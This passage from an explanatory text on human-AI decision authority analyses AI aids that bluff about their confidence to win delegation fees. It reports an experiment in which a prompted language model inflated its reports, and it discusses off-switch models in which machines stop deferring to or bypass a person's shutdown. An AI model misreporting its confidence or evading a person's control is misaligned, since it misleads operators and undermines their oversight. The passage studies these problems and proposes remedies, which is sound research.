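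Bluffing becomes risky only if the operator expects some of it. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, all aids are equally able, and she thinks there is a 50% chance that this one is honest. She also expects strategic aids to report high confidence every time. If the aid reports high confidence and fails, her belief in its honesty drops to 12.5%, and she will not use it again. If it succeeds, her belief drops only to 41%, and she will. (It drops even after a success because strategic aids send more high reports than honest ones.)

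With a hard task, a strategic aid has to weigh the fee now against a 60% chance of losing later fees. It would keep her trust by reporting low confidence, since she expects only honest aids to do that. So it always bluffs if the current fee is worth more than 60% of what it expects to earn later. With other levels of trust, the condition changes:

| Her belief that the aid is honest | Her trust after delegating on a high report | A strategic aid always bluffs on hard tasks |
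|---|---|---|
| 33% to 42% | Lost whatever the result | If the current fee is worth more than all later fees |
| 42% to 78% | Survives a success but not a failure | If the current fee is worth more than 60% of later fees |
| Above 78% | Survives either result | Always |

A strategic aid can therefore bluff more often when the operator trusts it more. An aid that gives more weight to later fees bluffs on only some hard tasks. In the middle band, it bluffs on one hard task in six when her belief in its honesty is 50%, and on about three in five when her belief is 70%. At these rates, she is undecided about using the aid again after a failure, and sometimes does.

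Making the aid even more patient makes the operator forgive more often but does not reduce the aid's bluffing. If she forgave no more often than before, a more patient aid would stop bluffing altogether. A failure would then look like bad luck again, and the aid could bluff without penalty.

Strategic aids can also under-report, which means claiming low confidence on an easy task. This benefits them only if the operator treats a low report as at least as good a sign as a high one. Honest aids report high confidence on every easy task, so strategic aids can bring this about only if they are in the majority. Even then, they must send high reports more often on hard tasks than on easy ones, by at least 43 percentage points if 30% of aids are honest. The fee does not affect this requirement. Few operators and aids seem likely to settle into such a pattern.

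### What the result depends on

The operator in the model never delegates a doubtful task just to test the aid, although a person who expected to use it for months might well. The aid knows its exact chance of success, and the operator's own work never fails. Her behaviour depends only on her current beliefs, not on the history that produced them.

Arghal and colleagues also exclude second rounds in which the operator refuses to delegate even though both sides would gain if she did. Without this restriction, the aid can still report honestly in the first round. In their example, the operator refuses to use the aid in the second round after a high report but uses it after a low one, and the lost fee exactly offsets what the aid would gain by bluffing. The restriction seems reasonable because this example looks contrived.

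The two-round limit deserves more caution. They argue that the second round can stand for the rest of a longer relationship, but trust that survives one failure may not survive a second. In the example where half of all tasks are easy, an operator's belief that the aid is honest would fall from 80% to 36% after one failed high report and to 8% after a second. The first drop would leave her just enough trust to delegate, but the second would not. An aid that expected many more tasks might therefore bluff less when trust is high than the model predicts.

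### A language model in the aid's place

Arghal and colleagues then gave the aid's role to gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight language model that OpenAI released in 2025. They told it whether its chance of success was 85% or 15% and let it report either figure. A finished task was worth 1, and the operator lost 0.5 in effort by doing it or 0.1 in fees by delegating it, so delegating was the better choice when the aid's chance of success was above 60%. They tested 100 combinations of the operator's beliefs and the aid's patience, with 20 easy and 20 hard tasks for each.

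The model reported high confidence on 98% of easy tasks and on 56% of hard tasks, even though it had information that it would probably fail at the hard ones. The prompt described the model as strategic, allowed it to make false reports and instructed it to maximise its own payoff. The experiment therefore measures how the model behaves when prompted to act as a self-interested aid, not how often it would deceive an ordinary user. The rate also varied with the wording of the prompt, from 62% to 86% across four other versions.

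When trust was high, the theory predicts a bluff on every hard task, but the model bluffed on 72%. It usually chose the report it had calculated to be worth more, but it underestimated the operator's trust. When she was certain to delegate after a high report, it estimated the chance at 68% on average. A model that predicted her better would probably inflate its reports more under the same instructions.

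In a second experiment, the model had to estimate its own chance of success. It answered multiple-choice mathematics questions twice, once normally and once as the aid in the game. The researchers compared 1,088 pairs of answers:

| | Asked normally | Asked in the game |
|---|---|---|
| Average stated confidence | 82.2% | 85.8% |
| Correct answers | 72.6% | 66.5% |
| Correct when confidence was 90% or more | 86.8% | 74.0% |
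| Extra confidence when right rather than wrong | 28.5 points | 13.9 points |

The gap between confidence and accuracy doubled, from 9.6 to 19.2 points. But stated confidence rose by only about 3.5 points, and the rest of the increase came from a fall in accuracy that the researchers could not explain. The confidence reports also became less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones, which is clearer evidence of distortion. In the game, 56% of the reports gave a confidence of exactly 100%.

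Other work suggests the problem also occurs outside this model. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) cites several studies in which language-model agents became less honest once honesty no longer gave them the highest payoff.

### Lost information and misplaced belief

Inflated reports lead the operator to delegate too much, and they hide which tasks are easy. Suppose that only 40% of tasks are easy in the worked example and that every aid is strategic and always reports high confidence. An operator who believes the reports delegates everything and averages 5, less than the 6 she could get alone. With an honest aid, she would have averaged 6.8. If she realises that the reports are worthless, she can do all the tasks herself and recover 1 of the 1.8 she lost. She cannot recover the other 0.8, because she cannot tell which tasks are easy.

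Arghal and colleagues repeated the calculation with reports they had measured from gpt-oss-120b. They found that an operator who takes the reports at face value loses 68% of the gains she could have made by delegating to an honest aid. Lost information accounts for 71% of that loss, so she would lose about 48% of the possible gains even if she understood the aid perfectly. The share of the loss due to lost information rises from 59% when 10% of aids are honest to 95% when 90% are.

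No human operator took part. The researchers also assumed that strategic aids always inflate their reports in the second round, and this assumption produces about two thirds of the loss. In the first round, where they used the measured reports, the loss is about 46% of that round's possible gains. This figure is still large, but it is a better guide to the loss this model's reports would cause.

They also calculated that if every aid is strategic, an operator who believes the aids' reports is better off without one unless more than 64% of aids have high ability. In their setup, a high-ability aid finds 80% of tasks easy and a low-ability aid 20%. If aids inflated their reports in the second round only as much as gpt-oss-120b did in the first, the threshold would be about 51%. Even if every aid had high ability, the operator would lose 36% of the possible gains.

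An operator can even do worse by knowing how aids report. When more than 73% of aids have high ability, an operator who knows how they report but underestimates their ability does worse on average than the trusting operator, because that operator turns away too many aids that are worth using.

### Changing what the aid is paid for

The operator may at least want to know about the fee. In experiments on biased recommendations, Chung and Harbaugh found that revealing an expert's incentives can improve communication but does not guarantee unbiased advice. Most of their subjects were somewhat reluctant to lie, which a designer cannot assume of a machine. In a pilot study with 180 people, reported in *Uncertainty is a Strategic Signal in Human–AI Decision Making*, Doula, Herzog and colleagues (2026) roughly halved participants' blind acceptance of wrong recommendations by telling them after each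 item whether the machine had been right and scoring their own decisions. But such feedback is hard to get when the operator sees the aid's results only after delegating, and a warier operator still cannot recover lost information.

A flat subscription removes the reason to overstate the aid's confidence on any single task, because the aid earns the same whether or not the operator delegates. But its maker usually pays for the computing that each task needs, so the maker might now gain if the aid reports low confidence and leaves the work to her. The maker would also still want her to renew.

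Paying the aid only for success does not by itself stop the bluffing. With a fee of 1 per success, the aid earns 0.4 on average by bluffing on a hard task and nothing by honestly giving a low report. The aid also has to lose something when it fails. Suppose it receives 1 for a success and pays the operator 1.5 for a failure. It then earns an average of 0.75 on an easy task and loses an average of 0.5 on a hard one, so it gains by reporting honestly. Both sides gain from delegation whenever the chance of success is above 60%.

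The operator could try to penalize the aid herself by threatening to drop it after any failure. If the aid's later fees were worth five times the current one, a bluff on a hard task would earn it 1 but lose it 3 in later fees on average. A high report on an easy task would lose it only 0.5 on average, so the aid would still send it. But the threat is not credible in the model. If the aid reports honestly, a failure is just bad luck, and she would lose 2 on every easy task if she dropped the aid. A contract can solve this problem by making the penalty binding.

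This works only if someone is liable for failures and both sides agree on what counts as one. Agreement is hard in a search because an empty sector does not prove that the aid was wrong. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) reports that one-off markets between language-model experts and customers largely broke down without liability. Customers came back when dealings were repeated, even though the experts still had poor incentives.

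Scoring rules reward accurate confidence directly. A rule is strictly proper if a forecaster gets the highest expected score only by reporting its true belief. The Brier score, for example, penalises the squared difference between the reported probability and the result, counting a success as 1 and a failure as 0. If the true chance is $p$ and the aid reports $r$, misreporting raises its expected penalty by $(r-p)^2$.

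This fails if the forecaster also cares about the decision. Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, gives the example of a weather forecaster with ties to the owner of a banquet hall. The mayor will use the forecast to decide where to hold a ceremony, so the forecaster has a reason to predict rain. Boutilier adds a payment that offsets the forecaster's stake in the decision, which requires knowing how large that stake is.

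Lovén and Tarkoma (2026), in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, instead let the aid overstate its chance of success and raise the operator's threshold for delegating to compensate. Suppose the operator benefits from delegating when the aid's chance of success is above 40%, and being chosen is worth 0.09 to the aid on the Brier scale. For an aid with a 40% chance, reporting 70% raises its expected Brier penalty by $(0.7-0.4)^2 = 0.09$, which exactly offsets the value of being chosen. If the operator delegates only when the report is at least 70%, only aids with a chance above 40% gain by meeting that threshold. She therefore makes the right choice every time, although many of the reports are false.

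With the numbers in the worked example, this would be expensive. She needs a success rate of 70%, so even the largest exaggeration, from 70% to 100%, worsens the aid's expected Brier score by only 0.09. If the aid's chance of success can take any value, she has to multiply the score by at least 11 to outweigh a fee of 1. An aid that reported 100% and failed would then owe about 11, more than the finished task is worth. The inflated reports would also mislead anyone who took them as probabilities. In Lovén and Tarkoma's example, every aid with a chance of success between 40% and 70% reports exactly 70%.

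Independent checks can also reveal how the aid would have done on tasks that the operator kept. If a check always exposed a bluff, and the aid then lost later fees worth five times the current one, checking slightly more than one in five high reports would be enough to deter bluffing. But a single failure does not prove a bluff, because it does not show what the aid believed. Lovén and Tarkoma show that the number of results needed to detect inflation grows with the inverse square of its size. Detecting ten points of inflation takes on the order of 100 results, and detecting five points takes four times as many.

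*Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) combines audits with a scoring rule that cancels the benefit of winning the task. Language-model agents inflated their reported confidence when it determined who got the work. When they had help calculating their payoffs, they inflated it much less under this scheme, but an ordinary scoring rule also reduced the inflation substantially. The scheme's guarantees assume that the audits do not depend on what the agents report and that the designer has correctly modelled the benefits the platform controls. They do not cover agents that collude or that benefit outside the platform from being chosen.

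## Who should have the final say

In the cases so far, it was already fixed who had the final say. The search coordinator could always keep her own pick, and the supervisor of the grocery-shelf robot could always take over. But whoever sets up such a system has to choose who decides. Economists, computer scientists and philosophers have modelled this choice and reached different answers, mainly because their assumptions differ about how well people use what they know.

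### Formal and real authority

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, which is the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over the decision and lies with whoever's judgement in fact settles it. Formal authority is therefore another name for final authority.

A coordinator who sends the drones wherever the aid recommends, without weighing the recommendation, has only formal authority. The obedient operator in the MIT experiments, who accepted every plan over 27 missions, was in this position by design. But a high acceptance rate does not prove that a coordinator lacks real authority, because she still has it if she checks each recommendation and would reject a bad one, even if no bad one comes up during her shift.

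*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* argues that subordinates in firms gain real authority when there is too much to decide or when decisions are urgent. Both conditions are common in a night search. If the coordinator has to approve a new plan for ten drones every minute, her approval may be recorded without giving her much real authority over the plans.

### Authority as a reason to pay attention

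*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) adapts Aghion and Tirole's model to an organisation with an employee and an AI. There are many possible plans, and at first nobody knows which are good. The organisation's favourite plan is worth $B$ to it and $\beta b$ to the employee. The employee's favourite is worth $b$ to her and $\alpha B$ to the organisation. Both $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are between 0 and 1, and a value near 1 means that the two sides nearly agree. The remaining plans are bad enough that doing nothing is better than choosing blindly.

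The game has four steps:

1. The organisation gives either the employee or the AI the right to decide.
2. The employee chooses her effort $e$, which is also her chance of learning what the plans are worth. Effort costs her $g(e)$.
3. The AI learns what the plans are worth with probability $E$, at no cost. Whichever of the two lacks the right to decide reports what it has found, and the other can verify the report.
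4. The decider picks a plan, or does nothing if neither of them has found one.

An employee with authority picks her favourite plan if she has found it and otherwise follows the AI. An AI with authority picks the organisation's favourite if it has found it and otherwise follows her. On average, the organisation gets

$$\text{employee decides: } e\,\alpha B + (1-e)\,E B \qquad \text{AI decides: } E B + (1-E)\,e\,\alpha B$$

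For a given effort, the AI should usually decide, because it picks the plan the organisation prefers. But her effort depends on who decides. If she has authority, finding her favourite plan gains her $b$, minus the $E\beta b$ she could expect from the AI anyway. If the AI has authority, her work matters only when the AI finds nothing. She therefore works until the cost of a little more effort equals the gain:

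$$g'(e) = (1-E\beta)\,b \ \text{ with authority}, \qquad g'(e) = (1-E)\,b \ \text{ without it}$$

The human operator works at least as hard when she has the final say as when she doesn't, but she works less in both cases when the AI is better. Athey and colleagues warn that people may "fall asleep at the wheel".

For a numerical case, take a search service that values its favourite plan at 10 and the coordinator's at 9. She values her own favourite at 0.9 and the service's at 0.45, and effort costs her $e^2/2$. The equations then give these results:

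| Aid's chance of finding the plans | Her chance if she decides | Service's payoff | Her chance if the aid decides | Service's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | 90% | 8.10 | – | – |
| 40% | 72% | 7.60 | 54% | 6.92 |
| 60% | 63% | 7.89 | 36% | 7.30 |
| 80% | 54% | 8.54 | 18% | 8.32 |
| 90% | 50% | 9.00 | 9% | 9.08 |
| 100% | 45% | 9.55 | 0% | 10.00 |

The service should leave the decision to the coordinator unless the aid finds the plans more than 87.5% of the time. With this cost of effort, a simplified condition in the paper would favour the aid however often it finds the plans, but that condition inverts the ratio of the two effort levels. If the aid finds the plans 60% of the time, the coordinator always has formal authority and has real authority 63% of the time. She follows the aid in another 22% of cases, and neither finds anything in the remaining 15%.

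The table also shows why an organisation might invest less in making an AI reliable. An aid that works 60% of the time leaves the service worse off than having no aid, because the coordinator reduces their effort by more than the aid makes up for. The aid is worth having only if it works at least about 68% of the time. If engineers can't build one that works more than 60% of the time, the service would do better not to invest in it.

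A biased aid can be better than an unbiased one for the same reason. Suppose half the time the 60% aid recommends a plan worth 8 to the service and nothing to the coordinator. She has more to lose by leaving the choice to the aid, so her chance of finding the plans rises from 63% to 76.5%. The service then gets 8.15, more than with the unbiased aid or with none. Athey and colleagues call such an aid an antagonistic AI.

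The result is theoretical, and the paper has no data on how strongly people react to a better machine. The coordinator in the model also cares only about getting her favourite plan and saving effort, whereas a real one would want to find the walker. Athey and colleagues leave out other ways to keep people attentive, such as paying for careful checks. A service could also ask the coordinator to choose before she sees the recommendation. Their argument is a decent reason to let people decide when the machine still needs their help, but a much weaker reason to build a bad machine on purpose, because a coordinator who learned of the bias might ignore the aid's good advice too.

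### A machine that could bypass the operator

An organisation can give a person formal authority over a machine, but a capable machine might be able to take that authority away. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) study when a machine would choose to leave a person in charge. The machine's goal is to do what is good for the person, but it is unsure what that is. It can act without asking her, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for her to either let it proceed or switch it off.

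Suppose the action is worth 5 to her with probability 0.6 and −5 with probability 0.4. She knows which, but the machine does not.

- Acting at once is worth $0.6(5) - 0.4(5) = 1$.
- Switching off is worth 0.
- Deferring to a person who never errs is worth $0.6(5) = 3$, because she stops the action whenever it would do harm.

The machine gains 2 by deferring. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with an unerring person deferring is never worse than the best alternative, and that it is strictly better if the machine thinks the action could be either good or bad. If $U$ is the value of the action, the gain is

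$$\Delta = \min\{\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid U>0]\Pr(U>0),\ \mathbb{E}[-U \mid U<0]\Pr(U<0)\,\}$$

which is the smaller of 3 and 2 here. A machine that was certain of the action's value would gain nothing by asking. Nor would it gain if she pressed the switch at random, since the press would then tell it no more than a lightning strike.

People do err. If she makes the wrong choice with probability $e$ whether the action is good or bad, deferring is worth

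$$0.6(5)(1-e) - 0.4(5)e = 3 - 5e$$

This is more than 1 only if $e$ is below 0.4. A machine that acts at once will be wrong 40% of the time, so it should let her decide only if she is wrong less often than that. If it assigned the action a 0.95 probability of being good, it would defer only to someone who was wrong less than 5% of the time.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more realistic pattern of errors, in which people err mostly when little is at stake. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, later worked out the exact threshold for this pattern. If the machine's estimate of the action's value follows a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, it defers when

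$$|\mu| \le \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}$$

In this formula, $\beta$ measures how erratic the person is and is unrelated to the $\beta$ in Athey and colleagues' model. A machine with $\sigma = 2$ and $\beta = 1$ defers as long as it expects the action to be worth between −2 and 2. A machine that is too unsure will often fail to pick useful actions, so designers can't simply make it as unsure as possible.

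In the off-switch game, the person keeps the final say only as long as the machine expects her to judge better than it would alone. That sometimes seems correct. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off switch.

### When the machine is wrong about the person

In the game, the machine calculates the value of deferring from its own beliefs, which may be wrong. Suppose it estimates the probability that the action is good at 0.95 when the true probability is 0.6, and the person errs 10% of the time. The machine then values acting at 4.5 and deferring at 4.25, so it acts, even though acting is actually worth 1 and deferring 2.5.

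Carey (2017) makes a similar objection in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is the general framework behind the off-switch game. Carey gives examples in which a programmer's error in the machine's reward function removes its incentive to obey a shutdown command, and argues for systems that would obey under weaker assumptions. The discussion in *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* includes the reply that any method can fail if implemented wrongly, although some are more fragile than others. That is fair, but fragility matters more than usual here because people most need to be able to stop a machine when its beliefs are badly mistaken.

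*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) shows that a small amount of human error can be enough to make an assistant stop consulting its user. In its example, an assistant thinks its user's value for a hotel booking is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and asking a user who always answers correctly is worth 40.5. If she gives a misleading answer with probability $\varepsilon$, asking is worth $40.5 - 41\varepsilon$, so the assistant stops asking once $\varepsilon$ exceeds about 1.2%. People mishear, change their minds and lie about what they want, so an error rate of 1.2% is not unusual.

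One reply is that the assistant is right not to ask, because it has good reason to think she will like the hotel and a refusal is fairly likely to be a mistake. Neth accepts this for an assistant with sensible starting beliefs. But the off-switch game was attractive because designers would not have to specify people's preferences correctly, since the machine would defer and learn. If deference depends on the machine's starting beliefs, designers have to get those right instead, which is presumably just as hard.

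Neth also distinguishes between deferring to the user and learning from the user's answer. If the assistant could hear the answer and still choose its own action, it would never do worse by listening. With an error rate of 2%, however, it would book the hotel whatever the answer was, so the user would be consulted but have no real authority.

Neth also objects that a machine may not value information. The standard proof that free information never hurts assumes that the machine maximises expected utility and is certain that it will update its beliefs correctly. A machine that gives extra weight to the worst outcome may prefer not to ask, because the answer might mislead it. Designers could avoid building such machines, but many people are cautious in this way and may want their machines to be too. Correct updating is also computationally intractable in general, so a real machine has some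 reason to doubt that it will update correctly.

For most decision aids, this objection seems less pressing than the one about human error, because a designer can put the approval step outside the machine's control. If a drone physically can't take off without the coordinator's signal, she keeps formal authority regardless of the aid's estimates. The game still helps the designer decide when to require approval. In the first example, requiring approval lowers the average result from 1 to 0.5 if the coordinator errs half the time.

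*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about uncertainty, using a model in which the person's message helps the machine estimate what she wants. When the person makes mistakes, the machine will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about her preferences, and even then it may not defer.

### Private information and several machines

The original game also assumes that the person knows everything the machine knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption. In their example, an assistant has code that will delete some files. The user knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and the assistant knows whether the code is of the older or newer type. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

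| | Older code | Newer code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user can't tell which type of code it has. Her best response is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, which is worth $(-1+5)/4 = 1$ on average. If the assistant instead runs older code without asking and asks only about newer code, the average rises to $(3-1+5)/4 = 1.75$. The pair does better this way even though the user never makes a mistake given what she knows.

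If the assistant told her the type of code, she could approve only the two good combinations, which would raise the average to 2. Garber and colleagues prove that if either side can pass on everything it has observed, the other can safely make all the decisions. Partial improvements are less predictable. In some of their examples, giving the person more information makes the best assistant defer less often. A search service that wants the coordinator to decide should therefore make sure the aid can tell her what it has seen as well as what it recommends.

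Several machines can also undermine a person's authority even when each would respect it alone. In an example from Agrawal and colleagues, two AI agents each control an advertising campaign, and a manager can stop either one. Each agent expects its own campaign to do well and the other's to do badly. If the other campaign is off, each agent prefers asking the manager, with an expected payoff of 0.49, to launching without asking, with 0.48. When both are active, an agent that asks risks having the manager run only the other campaign. In the only equilibrium without random choices, both launch without asking. Their expected payoffs are then −0.10 and 0.10, compared with 0.39 and 0.40 if both asked.

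This cannot happen if the value of both actions together is the sum of their separate values. Teams of drones rarely meet that condition because their tasks depend on one another. A designer would be wise to have one planner ask the operator about the whole team instead of having each drone ask separately.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Even a well-informed operator with the final say can use the aid's advice badly. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, February 2026) models one such mistake, called correlation neglect. The operator and the aid each form an estimate from clues, some of which they share. The operator treats the two estimates as independent, so she counts the shared clues twice.

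Suppose that the coordinator has to estimate how far the walker has gone. Before seeing any clues, she has general knowledge worth ten clues. She then learns ten clues, and the aid learns its own. The table gives the average squared error, scaled so that general knowledge alone would give 1:

| Who decides | Aid has 20 clues, 8 of them shared | Aid has 5 clues, 4 of them shared |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator alone | 0.500 | 0.500 |
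| Aid alone | 0.333 | 0.667 |
| Coordinator with the aid, ignoring the overlap | 0.350 | 0.528 |
| Coordinator with the aid, allowing for the overlap | 0.327 | 0.493 |

The figures for a coordinator who ignores the overlap come from the formula

$$\frac{1}{k+h+a} + \frac{2\lambda a}{(k+h+a)^2}$$

Here $k$, $h$ and $a$ measure the information in her general knowledge, her clues and the aid's clues, with ten clues counting as 1. The overlap $\lambda$ is the share of the aid's clues that she already has. The first term is the error she would make if the clues really were separate, and the second is the extra error caused by overlap.

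With the strong aid, the service would do better to use the aid's estimate alone. At 40% overlap, this is true once the aid has more than about 17 clues. With the weak aid, the coordinator would do better not to see its advice. If the overlap is above 75% in this example, she and the aid together never beat the better of the two alone, so the aid should decide as soon as it has more clues than she does.

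These results disappear if the coordinator correctly allows for the overlap. She can always ignore the aid or copy its estimate exactly, so having both sources can't leave her worse off than having either one alone. If she has information that the aid lacks, she can usually improve on the aid's estimate. The case for letting the aid decide therefore comes entirely from her failure to allow for the overlap, not from the aid's greater ability.

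Amin and colleagues conclude that as the aid improves, it will eventually do better alone unless people learn to use it better. They suggest training people, separating new information from old on the screen, and building machines that predict what people miss. An aid that listed its clues would help the coordinator notice that she already knew eight of them. Heintzman and Williams's aid makes this overlap harder to notice when it repeats the choice it predicted she would make, since she may take the repetition as independent support.

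Amin and colleagues did not test the model experimentally, though they cite a study in which AI predictions made radiologists' diagnoses worse in some cases. The model also assumes that the operator knows how accurate she and the aid are. A coordinator who also misjudged these accuracies could lose more, or by luck less. The model gives a service that is thinking of removing her authority reason to find out first whether she double-counts and whether a better display would stop it.

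### Delegating to an aid with different goals

Amin and colleagues' aid has the same objective as the operator, an accurate estimate. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (December 2025), Herrmann, Qian and colleagues examine when it is rational for a person to delegate to an agent whose goals may differ from their own. The person is uncertain about the agent's beliefs and goals.

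Unless the operator trusts the agent enough to delegate every possible decision, there is some decision she would rather make herself. If the two have the same goals, this trust requires that whenever she learns that the agent expects some quantity to be at least a certain amount, she comes to expect that too. If their goals may differ, it requires something stronger. Once she knows what the agent believes and wants, the agent must share every strict preference she then has between two actions.

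Delegating a particular kind of decision requires much less. In one of Herrmann and colleagues' examples, a box contains −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability, and Alice can open it or leave it. Opening it is worth 2 on average, so she should. Bob can rule out one of the two wrong values before deciding. If he wanted the same as Alice, letting him decide would be worth 2.33. But Bob values all three possible contents either 4 points more or 3 points less than she does, with equal probability. He sometimes opens the box when, by Alice's values, he should leave it, and sometimes does the reverse, so delegating is worth only about 1.92. If his values differed from hers by half a point either way, he would make the same choices as an aligned agent, and Alice should delegate.

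Misalignment matters to the extent that it changes decisions. An aid that gives slightly too much weight to battery life might still choose well which moorland sector to search next, because the best sector is usually much better than the others, but it would be bad at deciding whether to risk a drone in a gale.

Herrmann and colleagues also consider reach, meaning the options an agent has and a person lacks. In another example, Alice and Bob have identical beliefs and goals, but Alice has access to three kinds of box and Bob to five. When each chooses well, Alice gets 0.67 on average and Bob gets 1.9, so she should let him act for her even if he charges a fee of 1. Greater reach can also make delegation more dangerous, because a misaligned agent with more options can do things Alice could not have done even by mistake.

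The coordinator needs to know roughly how accurate and how misaligned the aid is, which is difficult in practice. An aid that misreports its confidence to win work makes both harder to judge. Herrmann and colleagues suggest that a person could learn by delegating repeatedly and comparing results, but they warn that trial and error suits low stakes better than high ones. The coordinator might let the aid assign drones on open ground for a month of exercises and keep decisions about cliffs and quarries for herself. Their results support dividing decisions this way much better than they support a single rule about who has the final say.

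### Reasons that do not rest on accuracy

In all of these models, who should have the final say depends on the results. There are other reasons to let a person decide, and these may still hold when the machine is somewhat more accurate.

One argument for giving the human operator the final say is that she can be held responsible. After a failed search for a missing walker, the family can ask the coordinator why she sent no drone to the quarry, and her service can retrain or dismiss her. An autonomous aid can produce an explanation, but nobody can hold it to account in the same way. This argument works only if the coordinator has real authority. If she had four seconds to approve each plan, blaming her would be unfair and might also shield the people who designed the system.

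Legitimacy matters most when a choice sets one person's interests against another's. If two people are missing and there are only enough drones to search for one, better predictions don't determine who should come first. The public may reasonably want someone accountable to them to make that decision, rather than leave it to weights chosen by a vendor. But a coordinator's snap judgement isn't automatically more legitimate than a published rule that a machine applies consistently. Legitimacy is therefore a clearer reason for humans to control the aid's goals than for them to approve every assignment.

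Local knowledge is a different sort of reason because it ultimately concerns accuracy. Athey and colleagues point out that decisions often involve information that is hard to digitise. The coordinator may have heard from the walker's sister that he always avoids water. Testing the aid on past records would not show what it misses in such cases, so the aid could look more accurate than it is. The argument for giving the coordinator the decision weakens if she can tell the aid what she knows, but much local knowledge is hard to put into a form the aid can use.

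The European Union's AI Act also requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that people can understand their limits, stay alert to over-reliance, disregard or reverse their outputs, and stop them. The EU postponed this requirement in 2026 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). It now applies from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

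Keeping a person in charge for these reasons may lower the service's payoff only slightly. In the numerical case built on Athey and colleagues' model, a service with a 90% aid gets 9.00 if the coordinator decides and 9.08 if the aid does. Many services would gladly give up 0.08 to have someone who can answer for the decision. With a perfect aid, the difference rises to 0.45, and the service would have to decide whether accountability was worth that much.
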